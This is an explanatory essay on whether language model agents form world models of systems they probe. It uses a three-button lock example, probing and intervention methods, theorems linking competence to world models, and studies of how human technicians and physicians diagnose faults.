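# Do Language Model Agents Build Internal Models of the Systems They Probe?

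## What counts as modelling a system

A person facing an unfamiliar machine, program or game can work out how it operates and reason from that, or can act on its resemblance to familiar ones. A common claim is that human experts understand the architecture of the systems they work on, while language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only match patterns. *Why LLMs Can't Build Software*, a 2025 essay from the code editor company Zed, makes this claim bluntly. Its author, who has interviewed many software engineers, writes that effective ones stand out by "their ability to build and maintain clear mental models". The essay argues that language models lack this ability because they assume the code they wrote works, and when a test fails they guess whether the code or the test is at fault. It bases this on working experience and reports no measurements.

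Tenenbaum (2026) makes a more theoretical version of this claim in *Language Is Not All You Need*. He argues that brains, even those of mice, form models of the physical world from the start, whereas language models start with mechanisms for learning predictive patterns, and their developers hope that world models will emerge. But in his account, people don't rely only on models. They judge an action partly by simulating it and partly by remembering how similar actions turned out. Whether either claim is true, about people or about language models, depends a good deal on what "having a model" means.

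### The agent and its loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To act on anything, it needs surrounding software called a harness. The harness gives the model a task and a first observation, such as the contents of a screen, and the model writes an action. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record so far, and passes the record back to the model, which writes its next action. A language model agent is a language model running in this loop. A query is an action that an agent or a person takes to learn how a system behaves, such as pressing a button to see what happens or running a program on an odd input.

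### States, transitions and world models

Suppose an agent is probing a lock with three buttons and a bolt. Button 3 releases the bolt only if the agent has pressed button 1 an odd number of times since the last reset. Button 2 does nothing. Once open, the lock stays open until the next reset. After each press, the agent sees only whether the bolt is open or shut.

The state of a system at a given moment is everything about it, visible or hidden, that affects what it will do next. This lock has three states: shut with an even count, shut with an odd count, and open. Its transition function, usually written δ, gives the next state for each state and action. δ(even, 1) = odd, δ(odd, 1) = even and δ(odd, 3) = open, and the other six combinations leave the state unchanged. While the bolt is shut, even and odd counts look the same, so an agent cannot tell what button 3 will do just by looking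 at the lock and must also remember something about what happened earlier.

A model of the lock needs to track only the lock's state, which takes less information than a running total of presses. Two histories lead to the same state when every continuation would produce the same results after both. Pressing 1 once therefore leads to the same state as pressing it three times, but not as pressing it twice, because pressing 3 next opens the lock after one press and not after two. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), a study of agents that play unfamiliar games, uses the same test to define what an agent must remember. Any summary of the past that is good enough for prediction must distinguish every pair of histories that some continuation could tell apart. The idea comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem in formal language theory. As *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of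 Finite State Machines* (2020) explains, the smallest machine that reproduces a given behaviour has exactly one state for each class of equivalent histories. The smallest machine for the lock has three states, however long the histories grow.

A world model is a representation of a system's states and of how actions change them, usable to predict outcomes not yet seen. Researchers also use the term more loosely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that a network represent the current state, and leave the effects of actions for later work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies the term to any text generator that predicts the next observation from the history and the current action, regardless of its internal workings. A complete look-up table would meet that description. Li and colleagues reject such cases. They argue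 that a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, but that it would be unhelpful to say the program has a model of the game. A table cannot predict the outcome of a sequence that is not on its list.

### What a pattern-matcher predicts

Pattern-matching means choosing an action or a diagnosis because the present case resembles earlier ones, without representing how the system works. Suppose an agent has run three trials on the lock, resetting it before each. The sequences 2, 2, 2, 3 and 1, 1, 2, 3 left it shut, and 2, 2, 1, 3 opened it. The agent must now predict whether 1, 1, 1, 3 will open it.

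A crude pattern-matcher predicts the result of 1, 1, 1, 3 from the closest earlier trial. That trial, 1, 1, 2, 3, differs by one press and left the lock shut, so the pattern-matcher wrongly predicts "shut". *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines a more capable kind, which swaps fragments that have given the same results in the same contexts. The starting pairs 1, 1 and 2, 2 gave the same result when followed by 2, 3, so they count as interchangeable. Since 2, 2, 1, 3 opened the lock, this method correctly predicts that 1, 1, 1, 3 will too. The paper uses "coverage" to mean all the inputs that such swaps can connect to an observed one. Outside coverage, the method gives no basis for a prediction. When Chang and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks with 50 possible answers, accuracy outside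 coverage stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long the training ran.

An agent that has arrived at the odd-count rule faces no such boundary.

| Untried sequence | Closest earlier trial | Swapping fragments | Odd-count rule | The lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | shut | open | open | opens |
| Seventeen presses of 1, then 3 | shut | no prediction | open | opens |

The three trials fit another rule equally well: "The lock opens if the press just before 3 was a 1." This rule is false, but it is still a claim about how the lock works. The query 1, 2, 2, 3 would distinguish the two rules, and an agent that never tries it may be confident in a wrong model.

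The contrast between matching and modelling is also less sharp than the claim about experts suggests. Chang and colleagues found that, in networks that had succeeded within coverage, fragments with the same effect produced internal activity that clustered tightly by the intermediate state of the task. Similarly, a matcher that has learned which opening sequences of the lock are interchangeable has sorted short histories into even and odd. It has found two of the lock's states, but not the rule that would extend them to longer sequences.

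### Where an agent could hold a model

Training sets a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The weights can store knowledge of systems in the training data and general knowledge about keypads and switches. In ordinary use, the weights do not change while the agent works, so they cannot store the rule of a lock the agent is encountering for the first time.

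The network could track the lock in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads the record of presses. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector of activations called the residual stream. If the network tracks the lock there, something about that vector should differ between even and odd numbers of presses.

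The agent can also write the model down, either as a note ("1 is a toggle, 3 works when it is on") or as a short program that simulates the lock, called an executable model. What the agent writes can outlast its activations and even its conversation. In *Tycho*, the harness clears the conversation at the end of each game level but keeps the files.

People disagree over whether a written model is "internal". The definitions that *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (Mitchell, 2025) collects from the AI literature place world models in an organism's brain or in a neural network. By that standard, a Python file is a tool, like an engineer's wiring diagram. A correct file shows that the network was able to write it, but not that the network represents the lock while choosing the next press. The opposing argument is that the agent is the whole loop, including the file, and that the file can serve as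 a world model because running it predicts the results of presses that nobody has tried. It seems better to state where a model is than to argue over whether it is internal. But an agent can write down a correct rule and then ignore it when pressing buttons, so a written model, like any other, needs evidence that the agent uses it.

### Tests of behaviour

The simplest test is to ask for predictions of unseen cases, such as the seventeen presses, but correct predictions in easy cases are weak evidence. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop disks until the board is full. On a board 1,000 rows tall, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a valid prediction in more than 99% of positions, because columns are so rarely full. They therefore look for two kinds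 of error in how a model distinguishes states. A model can treat histories that lead to the same state as different (one press of button 1 and three presses), or treat histories that lead to different states as the same (one press and two).

A test of transfer after the system changes is harder to pass by memory. If the lock is rewired so that button 2 toggles it and button 1 does nothing, an agent with the odd-count rule has to swap two labels, while an agent that memorized sequences has to learn new ones. Vafa and colleagues ran a test of this kind on networks trained on Manhattan taxi routes to give directions. The directions were nearly perfect, but, as Quanta Magazine reported in 2025, performance dropped sharply when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random.

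A new fault also falls outside an agent's past cases. Suppose the wires of buttons 1 and 2 touch, so that either button toggles the count. Now 1, 2, 3 no longer opens the lock. An agent that matches the symptom to known faults and remedies (symptomatic search) might press 1 again before 3. The sequence 1, 2, 1, 3 opens the lock, but the fault is still there, unidentified. An agent that follows the structure of the lock and checks which parts work (topographic search) can ask what might have disturbed the count and try 2, 3 by itself. If that opens the lock, the agent has learned that button 2 now toggles the count.

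### Probes and causal interventions

An agent with enough stored patterns could in principle pass any of these tests, which is one reason researchers also examine the model's internal activations. They usually use a linear probe. For the lock, they would run the language model on several thousand press histories, record the activation vector *h* at some layer after the last press, and label each vector "odd" or "even". The probe computes *w·h* + *b*, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and a positive result counts as "odd". The researchers fit *w* and *b* on some of the histories and test the probe on the rest. High accuracy means that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

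The restriction to weighted sums matters because the activations also carry the presses themselves in some form, so a sufficiently powerful probe could do the counting on its own. Li and colleagues add that a network has learned a world model only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. The lock's count meets this condition, because no weighted sum of the raw presses separates odd counts from even ones once there are two or more presses. A probe's score can still be inflated in other ways. For example, if the odd counts in the sample happened to come from longer histories, the probe may be detecting length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, recommends training the same probe on random labels and on random representations to see how much of its accuracy doesn't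 depend on what the network has learned.

Even a flawless probe shows only that the information is present. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) pointed out that early work had largely assumed the network also uses it. Li and colleagues describe a simple way this assumption could fail: the activations have two parts, and the later layers read only the part that doesn't contain the world model. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) found that in BERT, an early language model from Google, how well a probe could extract a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on that property.

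To test for use, researchers make a causal intervention: they change the activations directly and see whether behaviour changes as the supposed representation predicts. The method of Elazar and colleagues erases information. In its simplest form it replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h·w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which removes the part of the vector that lies along the probe's direction *w*. If the agent used to press 3 at the right moments and now presses it at random, the information mattered. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, since the network may keep a second copy elsewhere.

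Writing in a false value is a stronger test of whether the model relies on a representation. An experimenter can run the model on the history 1, 1, copy the part of its activations along *w*, and substitute it for the same part during a run on the history 1. A model that relies on this representation should now expect button 3 to fail, even though that button would open the lock. Li and colleagues describe a well-known example, a network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote positive text when researchers held that neuron at one, and negative text when they held it at zero.

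Barez and colleagues warn that intervening on a network's activations can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a route that the network does not normally take. An intervention can therefore show that the activations influence the behaviour, but it does not fully explain the mechanism. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that replacing one component at a time cannot in general reveal whether that component's effect would persist if another component also changed. When they changed both components in a much-studied GPT-2 circuit, however, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

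### Partial models

Someone who knows that button 1 matters and button 2 does not, but has missed the odd-count rule, has a model of part of the lock. Whether an agent has a model is therefore seldom a yes-or-no question, and it is more useful to ask which differences between states the agent tracks, and in which situations. Mitchell describes a scale by the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas that ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer. For the solar system, the scale runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a clockwork model with moving planets) to a full simulator, which can also be used to predict what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

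A network's model may also operate on only some inputs, and Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. Or the model may contain only what the task requires. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently had exactly the same legal next moves as the true board.

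## Whether competent behaviour requires a model

An agent whose only task is to open the three-button lock can alternate between buttons 3 and 1. If the count starts odd, the first press releases the bolt, and if it starts even, the third press does. The agent never has to track the count, only which button it pressed last. Success at one task is therefore poor evidence of a model. Several theorems nevertheless prove that an agent that performs well enough must have a model. If they applied to language model agents, a high enough score would show that an agent has a model without anyone looking inside the network. How much the theorems prove depends on which tasks the agent has to do well and on what counts as a model.

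### The good regulator theorem

The best-known of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that acts on a system to keep the outcome steady, as a control tower does with airport traffic. Each combination of system state and regulator action produces one outcome. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how unpredictable they are.

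The proof starts by supposing that an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same situation, and that the two lead to different outcomes. The regulator could then make the outcomes more predictable by favouring the action whose outcome is already more common. But an optimal regulator can't be improved, so all the actions it takes in a given situation must lead to the same outcome, and it may as well always take the same one. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one action for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to actions a model, and concluded that brains and engineers alike must make models. They conceded that other regulators might do equally well without being models, but called those unnecessarily complex.

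A mapping from states to actions can be trivial, though. Suppose the task is to keep a shut lock shut. Always pressing button 2 does this perfectly. This policy assigns the same action to every state, so it is a model of the lock by Conant and Ashby's definition. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the same complaint about a regulator that copies its input to its output, and calls the 1970 paper's title and summary the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it never has to infer it. Even if the theorem were repaired to remove that assumption, it would show only that the regulator behaves as if it first reconstructs the state. The regulator might arrive at the same actions some other way.

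Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, agree that the original proof falls short of its title, and prove a different result. They consider a set of pairings of agent state and environment state that all count as success, where the combined system never leaves the set once it is in it. When the agent is in a given state, an observer can attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it. They prove that beliefs attributed this way always change consistently with what the agent does and senses, so every good regulator *can be interpreted* as having a model. But the button-2 presser has only one internal state, so its belief is always "the bolt is shut". Their example of such a case is a doorstop, which they contrast with a detective whose beliefs change with each clue. The theorem covers both, so it can't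 be used to tell which of them a language model agent resembles.

### Competence at many goals

A regulator has one goal, but in *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what follows if an agent is good at achieving many. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference as *General agents need world models*, though the newer title is closer to what it proves. They were responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can emerge without internal representations of it.

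Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one in full. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and stays the same over time. Every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions. The lock fits this description if it displays the count and resetting is one of the actions. To make one outcome uncertain, suppose that the lock is worn, and that pressing button 3 on an odd count releases the bolt only with probability *p*.

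The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next step or eventually. An experimenter can chain these into a longer goal, whose depth is the number of links. The experimenter can also join chains with "or", so that completing any one of them is enough. An agent is competent to depth *n* with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If δ = 0.2 and a perfect agent would succeed 50% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't choose its actions at random, but they assume nothing about its design or training.

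They prove that anyone who can watch such an agent choose can estimate every transition probability *P* in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the depth grows, even for an agent with a high failure rate, provided δ is below 1. However, the bound limits only the absolute error, so an agent's relative error on rare events can still be large. It could treat a one-in-a-thousand jam as impossible and still meet the condition at moderate depths.

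### Reading a probability from choices

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the estimate. Suppose *p* is 0.35, and an experimenter who doesn't know this can only set the agent goals and watch what it does. The experimenter offers a choice of two compound goals, each with a first press followed by 20 tries of button 3 on an odd count. If the agent presses 1 first, it must then open the bolt *at most k* times. If it presses 2 first, it must open the bolt *more than k* times. There is no time limit, so the agent can always restore an odd count for the next try, but it cannot influence how many tries succeed. Its first press is in effect a bet on whether the bolt will open more than *k* times.

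The experimenter repeats the offer with larger and larger values of *k*. The chances below come from the binomial distribution for 20 tries.

| *k* | At most *k* openings | More than *k* openings | First press, perfect agent | First press, agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | 1 | 1 |

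A perfect agent switches at *k* = 7, and 7/20 gives the correct value of 0.35. (The published algorithm subtracts half a try first, which gives 0.325.) An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has to switch at the same place, because choosing the worse side at 6 or 7 would lower its chance of success by more than that rate allows. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40. The theorem's guarantee is looser. For 20 tries, which make a goal of depth 41, and a failure rate of 0.2, it limits the error to about 0.12. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.01 would take about 2,850 tries, which requires an agent competent at goals about 5,700 links deep.

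Cifuentes (2026) proves in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that simpler goals, with just two alternative chains, are also enough. For instance, the experimenter can ask the agent to bet on either one success or a run of failures. With *p* = 0.35, a perfect agent prefers two failures in a row (probability 0.42) to one success, but prefers one success to three failures (0.27). From those two choices, the experimenter can infer that *p* is between 0.32 and 0.38.

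None of this works on an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step. If such an agent has to open the worn lock with its next press, and the count is odd, it presses 3 whether that works 35% or 95% of the time, because it only needs to know which action is best. Richens and colleagues prove the general version by considering an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices give no information about them.

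They also tried the extraction on agents in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each agent had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All of them failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, yet a simplified version of the procedure still worked. With a maximum goal depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. But these agents planned with an explicit model that they had built from their random steps. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that is known to be there, but not that an agent designed without one would develop one.

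### Recoverable information and usable maps

Richens and colleagues prove that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, its mapping from histories and goals to actions. They do not claim that the agent uses the model, for example to plan. An agent could answer all the questions about button 3 from a list that reads "press 2 for *k* up to 6, press 1 from 7 on". An experimenter can read *p* off that list, but the agent may have no way to apply *p* to anything else, such as predicting how many presses it will need to open the lock.

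An agent competent at *every* goal up to a given depth would need an extremely long list of this kind, since, as Cifuentes notes, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. It is plausible that a network with limited room might then do better to learn the transition probabilities and work out the answers, but this is an assumption about networks and not part of the proof. The proof requires competence at only a small set of goals for each transition. This makes the theorem more general, but also easier for an agent to satisfy with something that is not much like a map.

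The procedure can also miss a model that exists. An agent may know how the lock works but plan so badly that its choices don't reflect this knowledge, and Richens and colleagues accept that probing its activations might still reveal the model. They are more doubtful about causal interventions. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt sensibly when someone alters its representation of the world already assumes that it has a causal model, so the test risks being circular. This objection seems too strong, because an intervention can fail to produce the predicted behaviour, which would be evidence against the agent having such a model.

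### Hidden states and memory

The original lock hides the count, which breaks the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. Cifuentes drops this assumption and allows random choices. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent could achieve a rate of one half by tossing a coin at every offer, which would reveal nothing. The theorem holds even when all states look the same.

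Cifuentes explains that this is less impressive than it sounds because the goals have no deadline. After its first press, the agent can wander at random and still do as well as any agent could. It has to know *p* and calculate the bet, but it never has to know where it is. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead of the true states, a perfect agent might not need to know the dynamics at all. Cifuentes also warns that the result might not hold if taking time were penalised, as it often is in real tasks. In the games the Tycho agents play, for instance, every action counts against the score.

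To predict a system with hidden state, an agent needs a summary of the past that distinguishes any two histories after which the same continuation would give different results. This is the rule already applied to the lock. Lehmann and colleagues prove it in one step. If two such histories shared a code, the summary would yield the same prediction after both, and one prediction would be wrong. The rule sets a lower bound on the number of states the summary must distinguish. The current screen alone distinguishes too few states whenever a game has an undisplayed switch or timer that affects what happens later.

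This bound applies to prediction, and an agent can perform well without predicting everything, as alternating between 3 and 1 shows. Wentworth connects prediction to performance in his repaired version of the good regulator theorem. His regulator receives information in two parts and has to store a summary of the first until the second arrives and determines which of many tasks the regulator faces. Suppose the regulator always decides optimally, the summary is as small as possible, and the tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities of the system's states matters in at least one of them. Then the summary must contain exactly the probabilities of those states, given the first part. An agent that watches someone else press the buttons, and only afterwards learns what it has to do with the shut lock, would have to keep the odd-or-even count and nothing more.

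The condition about small summaries often does not hold for language model agents. If the harness passes the full record back to the model at every step, each history already has its own encoding. The agent then meets the lower bound before the network computes anything, even though it could still lose count. The bound matters more when the harness clears or shortens the record, because a note, file or other summary then has to preserve the state.

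### First contact

The theorems that infer a model from performance concern agents that are already competent on the system. An agent that has just encountered a system usually isn't. Take two worn locks that look identical. On an odd count, button 3 works 99% of the time in one lock and 1% of the time in the other. Suppose an agent that has tried neither lock is asked to bet on at most 10 openings or more than 10. It must use the same strategy for both locks. If it always picks the same side, it is almost certain to fail on one of them. If it tosses a coin, it does no better than the agent that Cifuentes has to exclude. General knowledge of locks doesn't help, so the agent cannot meet the competence condition until it has made some queries.

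An experimenter could let the agent explore first and then run the extraction from that point. A good estimate would show that the agent's weights and its record of the exploration together contain enough information to predict how the lock behaves. It would not show how efficiently the agent had explored, since the theorems set no limit on the number of queries, and an agent that needed 10,000 could pass as well as one that needed ten. Research on learning automata does count queries, but only for particular learning procedures, which a language model agent need not follow. An agent limited to a few dozen queries may finish or fail its task well before it is competent at enough goals for any of these theorems to apply.

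## How experts diagnose faults at work

A technician repairing a broken instrument is in much the same position as an agent meeting a new system, because each can make only a few queries and the job ends when the thing works. The claim that experts reason from a model of the system is partly a claim about what they do in this position, and researchers have tested it by watching them. Most asked their participants to think aloud and then analysed the transcripts, which psychologists call verbal protocols. Researchers have to infer a mental model from the actions and remarks recorded in a protocol, and the same protocol can often support more than one inference.

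### Quick checks along the signal path

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Danish atomic research establishment at Risø, wanted to design computer displays for control rooms and needed to know how people identify a fault. He and A. Jensen recorded electronics technicians thinking aloud as they repaired oscilloscopes, television receivers and multichannel analysers (which sort the pulses from a radiation detector by size), and reported the results in *Mental Procedures in Real-Life Tasks* (1974). The technicians had a reputation as efficient troubleshooters. They knew each instrument as users but did not specialise in repairing it. *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969) describes the early part of the work, which covered 30 cases. The later analysis drew on 40 protocols.

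The technician typically began by looking at the screen, but used it only to decide which subsystem to investigate. There he routinely replaced the parts that fail most often, such as vacuum tubes, and then worked through the circuit, comparing voltages and waveforms with their normal values. He seldom reasoned about how the circuit functioned. Even when the screen showed enough to identify the fault almost exactly, and the technician mentioned the relevant features aloud, he used them only to choose a subsystem. The technicians also used the standard method in cases that the experimenters had set up to have an obvious short cut.

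Rasmussen called this kind of diagnosis topographic search. The technician keeps a map of the signal's route in mind and judges at each point whether the signal is good or bad. The fault lies further along if the signal is good, and at that point or before it if the signal is bad. In symptomatic search, the technician matches symptoms to known faults. This can be simple recognition, as when a repairer sees a single bright line across a television screen and knows that the vertical deflection has failed. But in *Models of Mental Strategies in Process Plant Diagnosis* (1981), Rasmussen also called a search symptomatic when a person imagines a fault, works out what symptoms it would cause and compares them with the real ones. That takes a better model of the system than most topographic searches do, so the distinction between symptomatic and topographic search doesn't exactly match the one between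 pattern-matching and modelling.

A topographic search can rely on a very simple map. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) describes this map as the typical routes of signals through electronic circuits, with convenient measuring points and reference values. With such a map, a technician can predict what a working instrument will read at each point, but not what the screen will show if a particular resistor burns out. The technician has a model of the instrument's layout and normal state, but little knowledge of how faults change that state.

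Rasmussen and Jensen argued that the method is rational by the technician's own standards, though it looks wasteful to an engineer because it ignores information and uses more measurements than necessary. The technician wants to get the instrument working, not to explain why it failed, and a check takes seconds. Suppose a signal passes through 16 stages, one of which is dead. Checking the stages in order takes between eight and nine checks on average, or about a minute and a half at ten seconds each. A technician who studies the symptoms for five minutes and then finds the fault with one measurement makes far fewer checks but takes more than three times as long. The routine is also easier than reasoning from the symptoms, because he judges each reading good or bad on its own and doesn't have to remember earlier readings and combine them. It also works on instruments he has never repaired,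 whereas a deduction about one oscilloscope may be useless on the next.

When observations were unpleasant or risky to make, however, the technicians carefully considered the information they had in relation to "the anatomy and functioning of the system". Rasmussen also thought that design engineers work differently, because in the laboratory they usually can't look for deviations from a known normal state and have to reason from a basic understanding of the circuit.

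The protocols showed more order than an observer would have guessed from the men's actions alone. Their checks followed the signal's route, so it is reasonable to infer that they worked from a map of that route. What they said is weaker evidence for Rasmussen's further view that they fell into the routine by habit, because it was the easiest course, rather than choosing it.

### Reasoning from a diagram

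American military research on troubleshooting began with disappointment in training. *Mental Representation of Circuit Diagrams* (Geiselman, Samet and Wickens, 1983) quotes a 1979 review by Bond and Towne, who blamed the technician's mental map of the equipment, which they found "often incomplete, vague, or incorrect". A technician with such a map can run a series of tests that look sensible but never locate the faulty unit. So people who repair equipment for a living don't necessarily understand it, and studies of experts cover only a selected few of them.

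Geiselman and colleagues, working for the US Navy, first looked at whether better technicians had better mental diagrams of circuits. They asked people of different skill levels to reconstruct circuit diagrams and divide them into parts. Speed and errors differed considerably between skill levels, but the way people organised the diagrams varied so much within each level that the groups overlapped. The researchers concluded that the important difference was probably in how technicians use a diagram.

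In the next experiment, nine working technicians with an average of five years' experience and twelve trade-school students thought aloud as they worked on circuits on paper. They had to find and correct a fault, change what a circuit did, or fill in a missing part. One of the investigators, who did not know which transcripts came from experts, classified each by the person's approach. "Directed" transcripts had a plan with goals and if-then steps.

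| Task | Workable solutions (experts / novices) | Directed protocols (experts / novices) | Trial and error (experts / novices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fault | 50% / 20% | 67% / 60% | 0% / 0% |
| Change the function | 100% / 20% | 50% / 10% | 17% / 50% |
| Complete the circuit | 75% / 25% | 50% / 20% | 17% / 40% |

The experts tended to begin by learning how the circuit worked. They divided it into parts, labelled them and traced the flow of information through it. After each change they traced the effects, which novices rarely did. Rasmussen's technicians mostly avoided this kind of structural reasoning. The difference is probably because these experts were working from a drawing. A drawing has no voltages to measure, so they could only check a point in the circuit by working out what should be happening there.

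Experts and novices differed least in their approach to diagnosis itself. On the fault-finding task, novices' protocols were directed almost as often as experts', and both groups studied the circuit for a little over three minutes before starting. The experts still corrected more faults, so something other than a plan must have helped them. Their approaches differed much more when they had to change or complete a circuit, where comparing readings with a normal state wouldn't have been enough.

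A later Army study addressed the same question without giving participants faults to diagnose. For *Mental Models for Effective Training*, Hubal (2009) asked electronics maintainers at Fort Gordon to sort 39 descriptions and functions of test equipment into groups they chose themselves. On one of three statistically extracted dimensions, experts sorted the functions differently from novices, but not the descriptions. The experts also differed among themselves. Sorting can show how people classify their tools, but it is quite different from using them on a broken radio.

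### Avionics and the Sherlock tutor

*A Procedural Guide to Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hall, Gott and Pokorny, 1995) describes a US Air Force interview method for finding out the reasons behind each check. The method, called PARI (precursor, action, result and interpretation), grew out of studies of more than 200 aircraft maintenance technicians. One expert invents a fault, and a second tries to find it. At each step the solver gives a reason for the next check (the precursor) and names the action. The first expert supplies the result, and the solver interprets it. The solver also sketches the equipment. The solver isn't told the fault because experts who know the cause consider a much narrower range of hypotheses.

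Much of the work concerned the test stations for electronic boxes from F-15 fighters. A station sends a box the signals it would receive in the aircraft and measures the response. When a test fails, the fault may be in the box, in the cables and adapters, or in the station itself, which can contain over 300 cubic feet of electronics. One expert, R.K., first ruled out the box, cables and adapters. He then compared the results of several tests to narrow down the parts of the station that could be faulty, split the remaining parts, and checked a set of relays and the path to the meter. These stages largely matched the functional blocks in his own sketch.

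Novices started with components physically close to the symptom, whether or not those could plausibly have caused it. If that failed, their search looked random. They preferred swapping, which means replacing parts until the fault goes away. Intermediate technicians also relied on swapping, along with the station's computer diagnostics. Experts used both methods and also took measurements when appropriate, which requires knowing where to measure and what signal to expect.

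Hall and colleagues concluded that a deeper model of the system makes experts flexible. R.K.'s search fits that conclusion, though it was still topographic because he followed a map and eliminated regions. He drew on more knowledge of which circuits each test exercised than the Risø technicians seem to have used. The interview may make experts look more reflective than they are, because the interviewer asks for a reason at every step and someone acting out of habit can usually supply one.

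Training studies avoid part of this problem because they change what people know and then measure what they can do. In a small study without a control group, a human tutor taught seven novices to identify the components on the signal path and choose good checks. Their score for covering all the suspect parts rose from 84 to 100, and their score for efficiency rose from 37 to 92. Before the training, they had already been examining most of the right parts, but inefficiently.

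The Air Force programme then built a computer tutor, Sherlock, around a model of which components in an electronic test generate the signal, which route it and which measure it. Sixteen trainees spent about 20 hours each on its 34 problems, while sixteen matched trainees continued with ordinary on-the-job training. On a spoken troubleshooting test, the tutored group's average rose from 57 to 79 and the control group's from 53 to 59. The tutored group had just over two years on the job. Experienced technicians, who had more than nine, averaged 82.

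That is a large effect for 20 hours of work. But Sherlock taught procedures and strategy as well as the model, and nothing in the report suggests that the control group got as much practice on hard problems. The trial therefore shows that the whole package works, but not how much of the gain came from understanding the equipment.

Another of the programme's studies comes closer to isolating understanding, though it followed only six technicians. They had three to ten years' experience and were moving to an unfamiliar type of test station. They could question an expert while they practised, and then had to solve new problems alone. Everyone started at around 50 points. The four who improved most finished at about 64 on average, and more of their questions were about how the equipment was built and how it worked. The other two asked mainly how to look things up in the technical documentation,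 kept using the strategies from their old job even when the expert prompted them to change, and fell to 35. The four may have asked better questions because they already understood more, so asking about structure may not have caused their improvement.

### Recognition in medicine and firefighting

Physicians see many patients with similar diseases, so they can rely more on recognition than people repairing instruments that each fail in their own way. For *Medical Problem Solving*, Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka (1978) asked experienced physicians to examine actors who played patients, think aloud during the consultation, and comment on a video of it afterwards. The physicians formed their first hypotheses within minutes, from very little information, and considered only a handful at once. They used most of their later questions and tests to check these hypotheses. Physicians whom colleagues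 had named as outstanding diagnosticians did not reason measurably differently from the others, and a physician's performance on one case was a poor predictor of their performance on another.

The variation between cases is evidence against the idea that expertise is a general talent for building models, since such a talent should carry over from one case to another. Elstein and colleagues inferred that knowledge of the particular disease matters more than method. But that knowledge could be either a causal understanding of how the disease works or a memory of patients who had it, and the consultations don't show which.

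Patel and Groen (1986), in *Knowledge Based Solution Strategies in Medical Reasoning*, gave seven cardiologists a written case of acute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining. Each read it, recalled it, explained the underlying physiology and gave a diagnosis. The four who diagnosed it correctly gave explanations that ran forward, from the findings in the text to the diagnosis. The three who were wrong mixed this with backward reasoning in their explanations, going from a suspected disease to the findings it might explain.

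This seems to conflict with Elstein and colleagues, whose physicians worked from hypotheses almost from the start, but the tasks were different. The cardiologists read the entire case before explaining it, so someone who guessed endocarditis at the second line could still write an explanation that reasons forward from the findings to the diagnosis. Forward reasoning is also not the same as recognition. Patel and Groen modelled the successful explanations as chains of causal rules, as one would expect when the question is about physiology. Experiments on causal knowledge are needed to establish whether the cardiologists needed those rules to reach the diagnosis.

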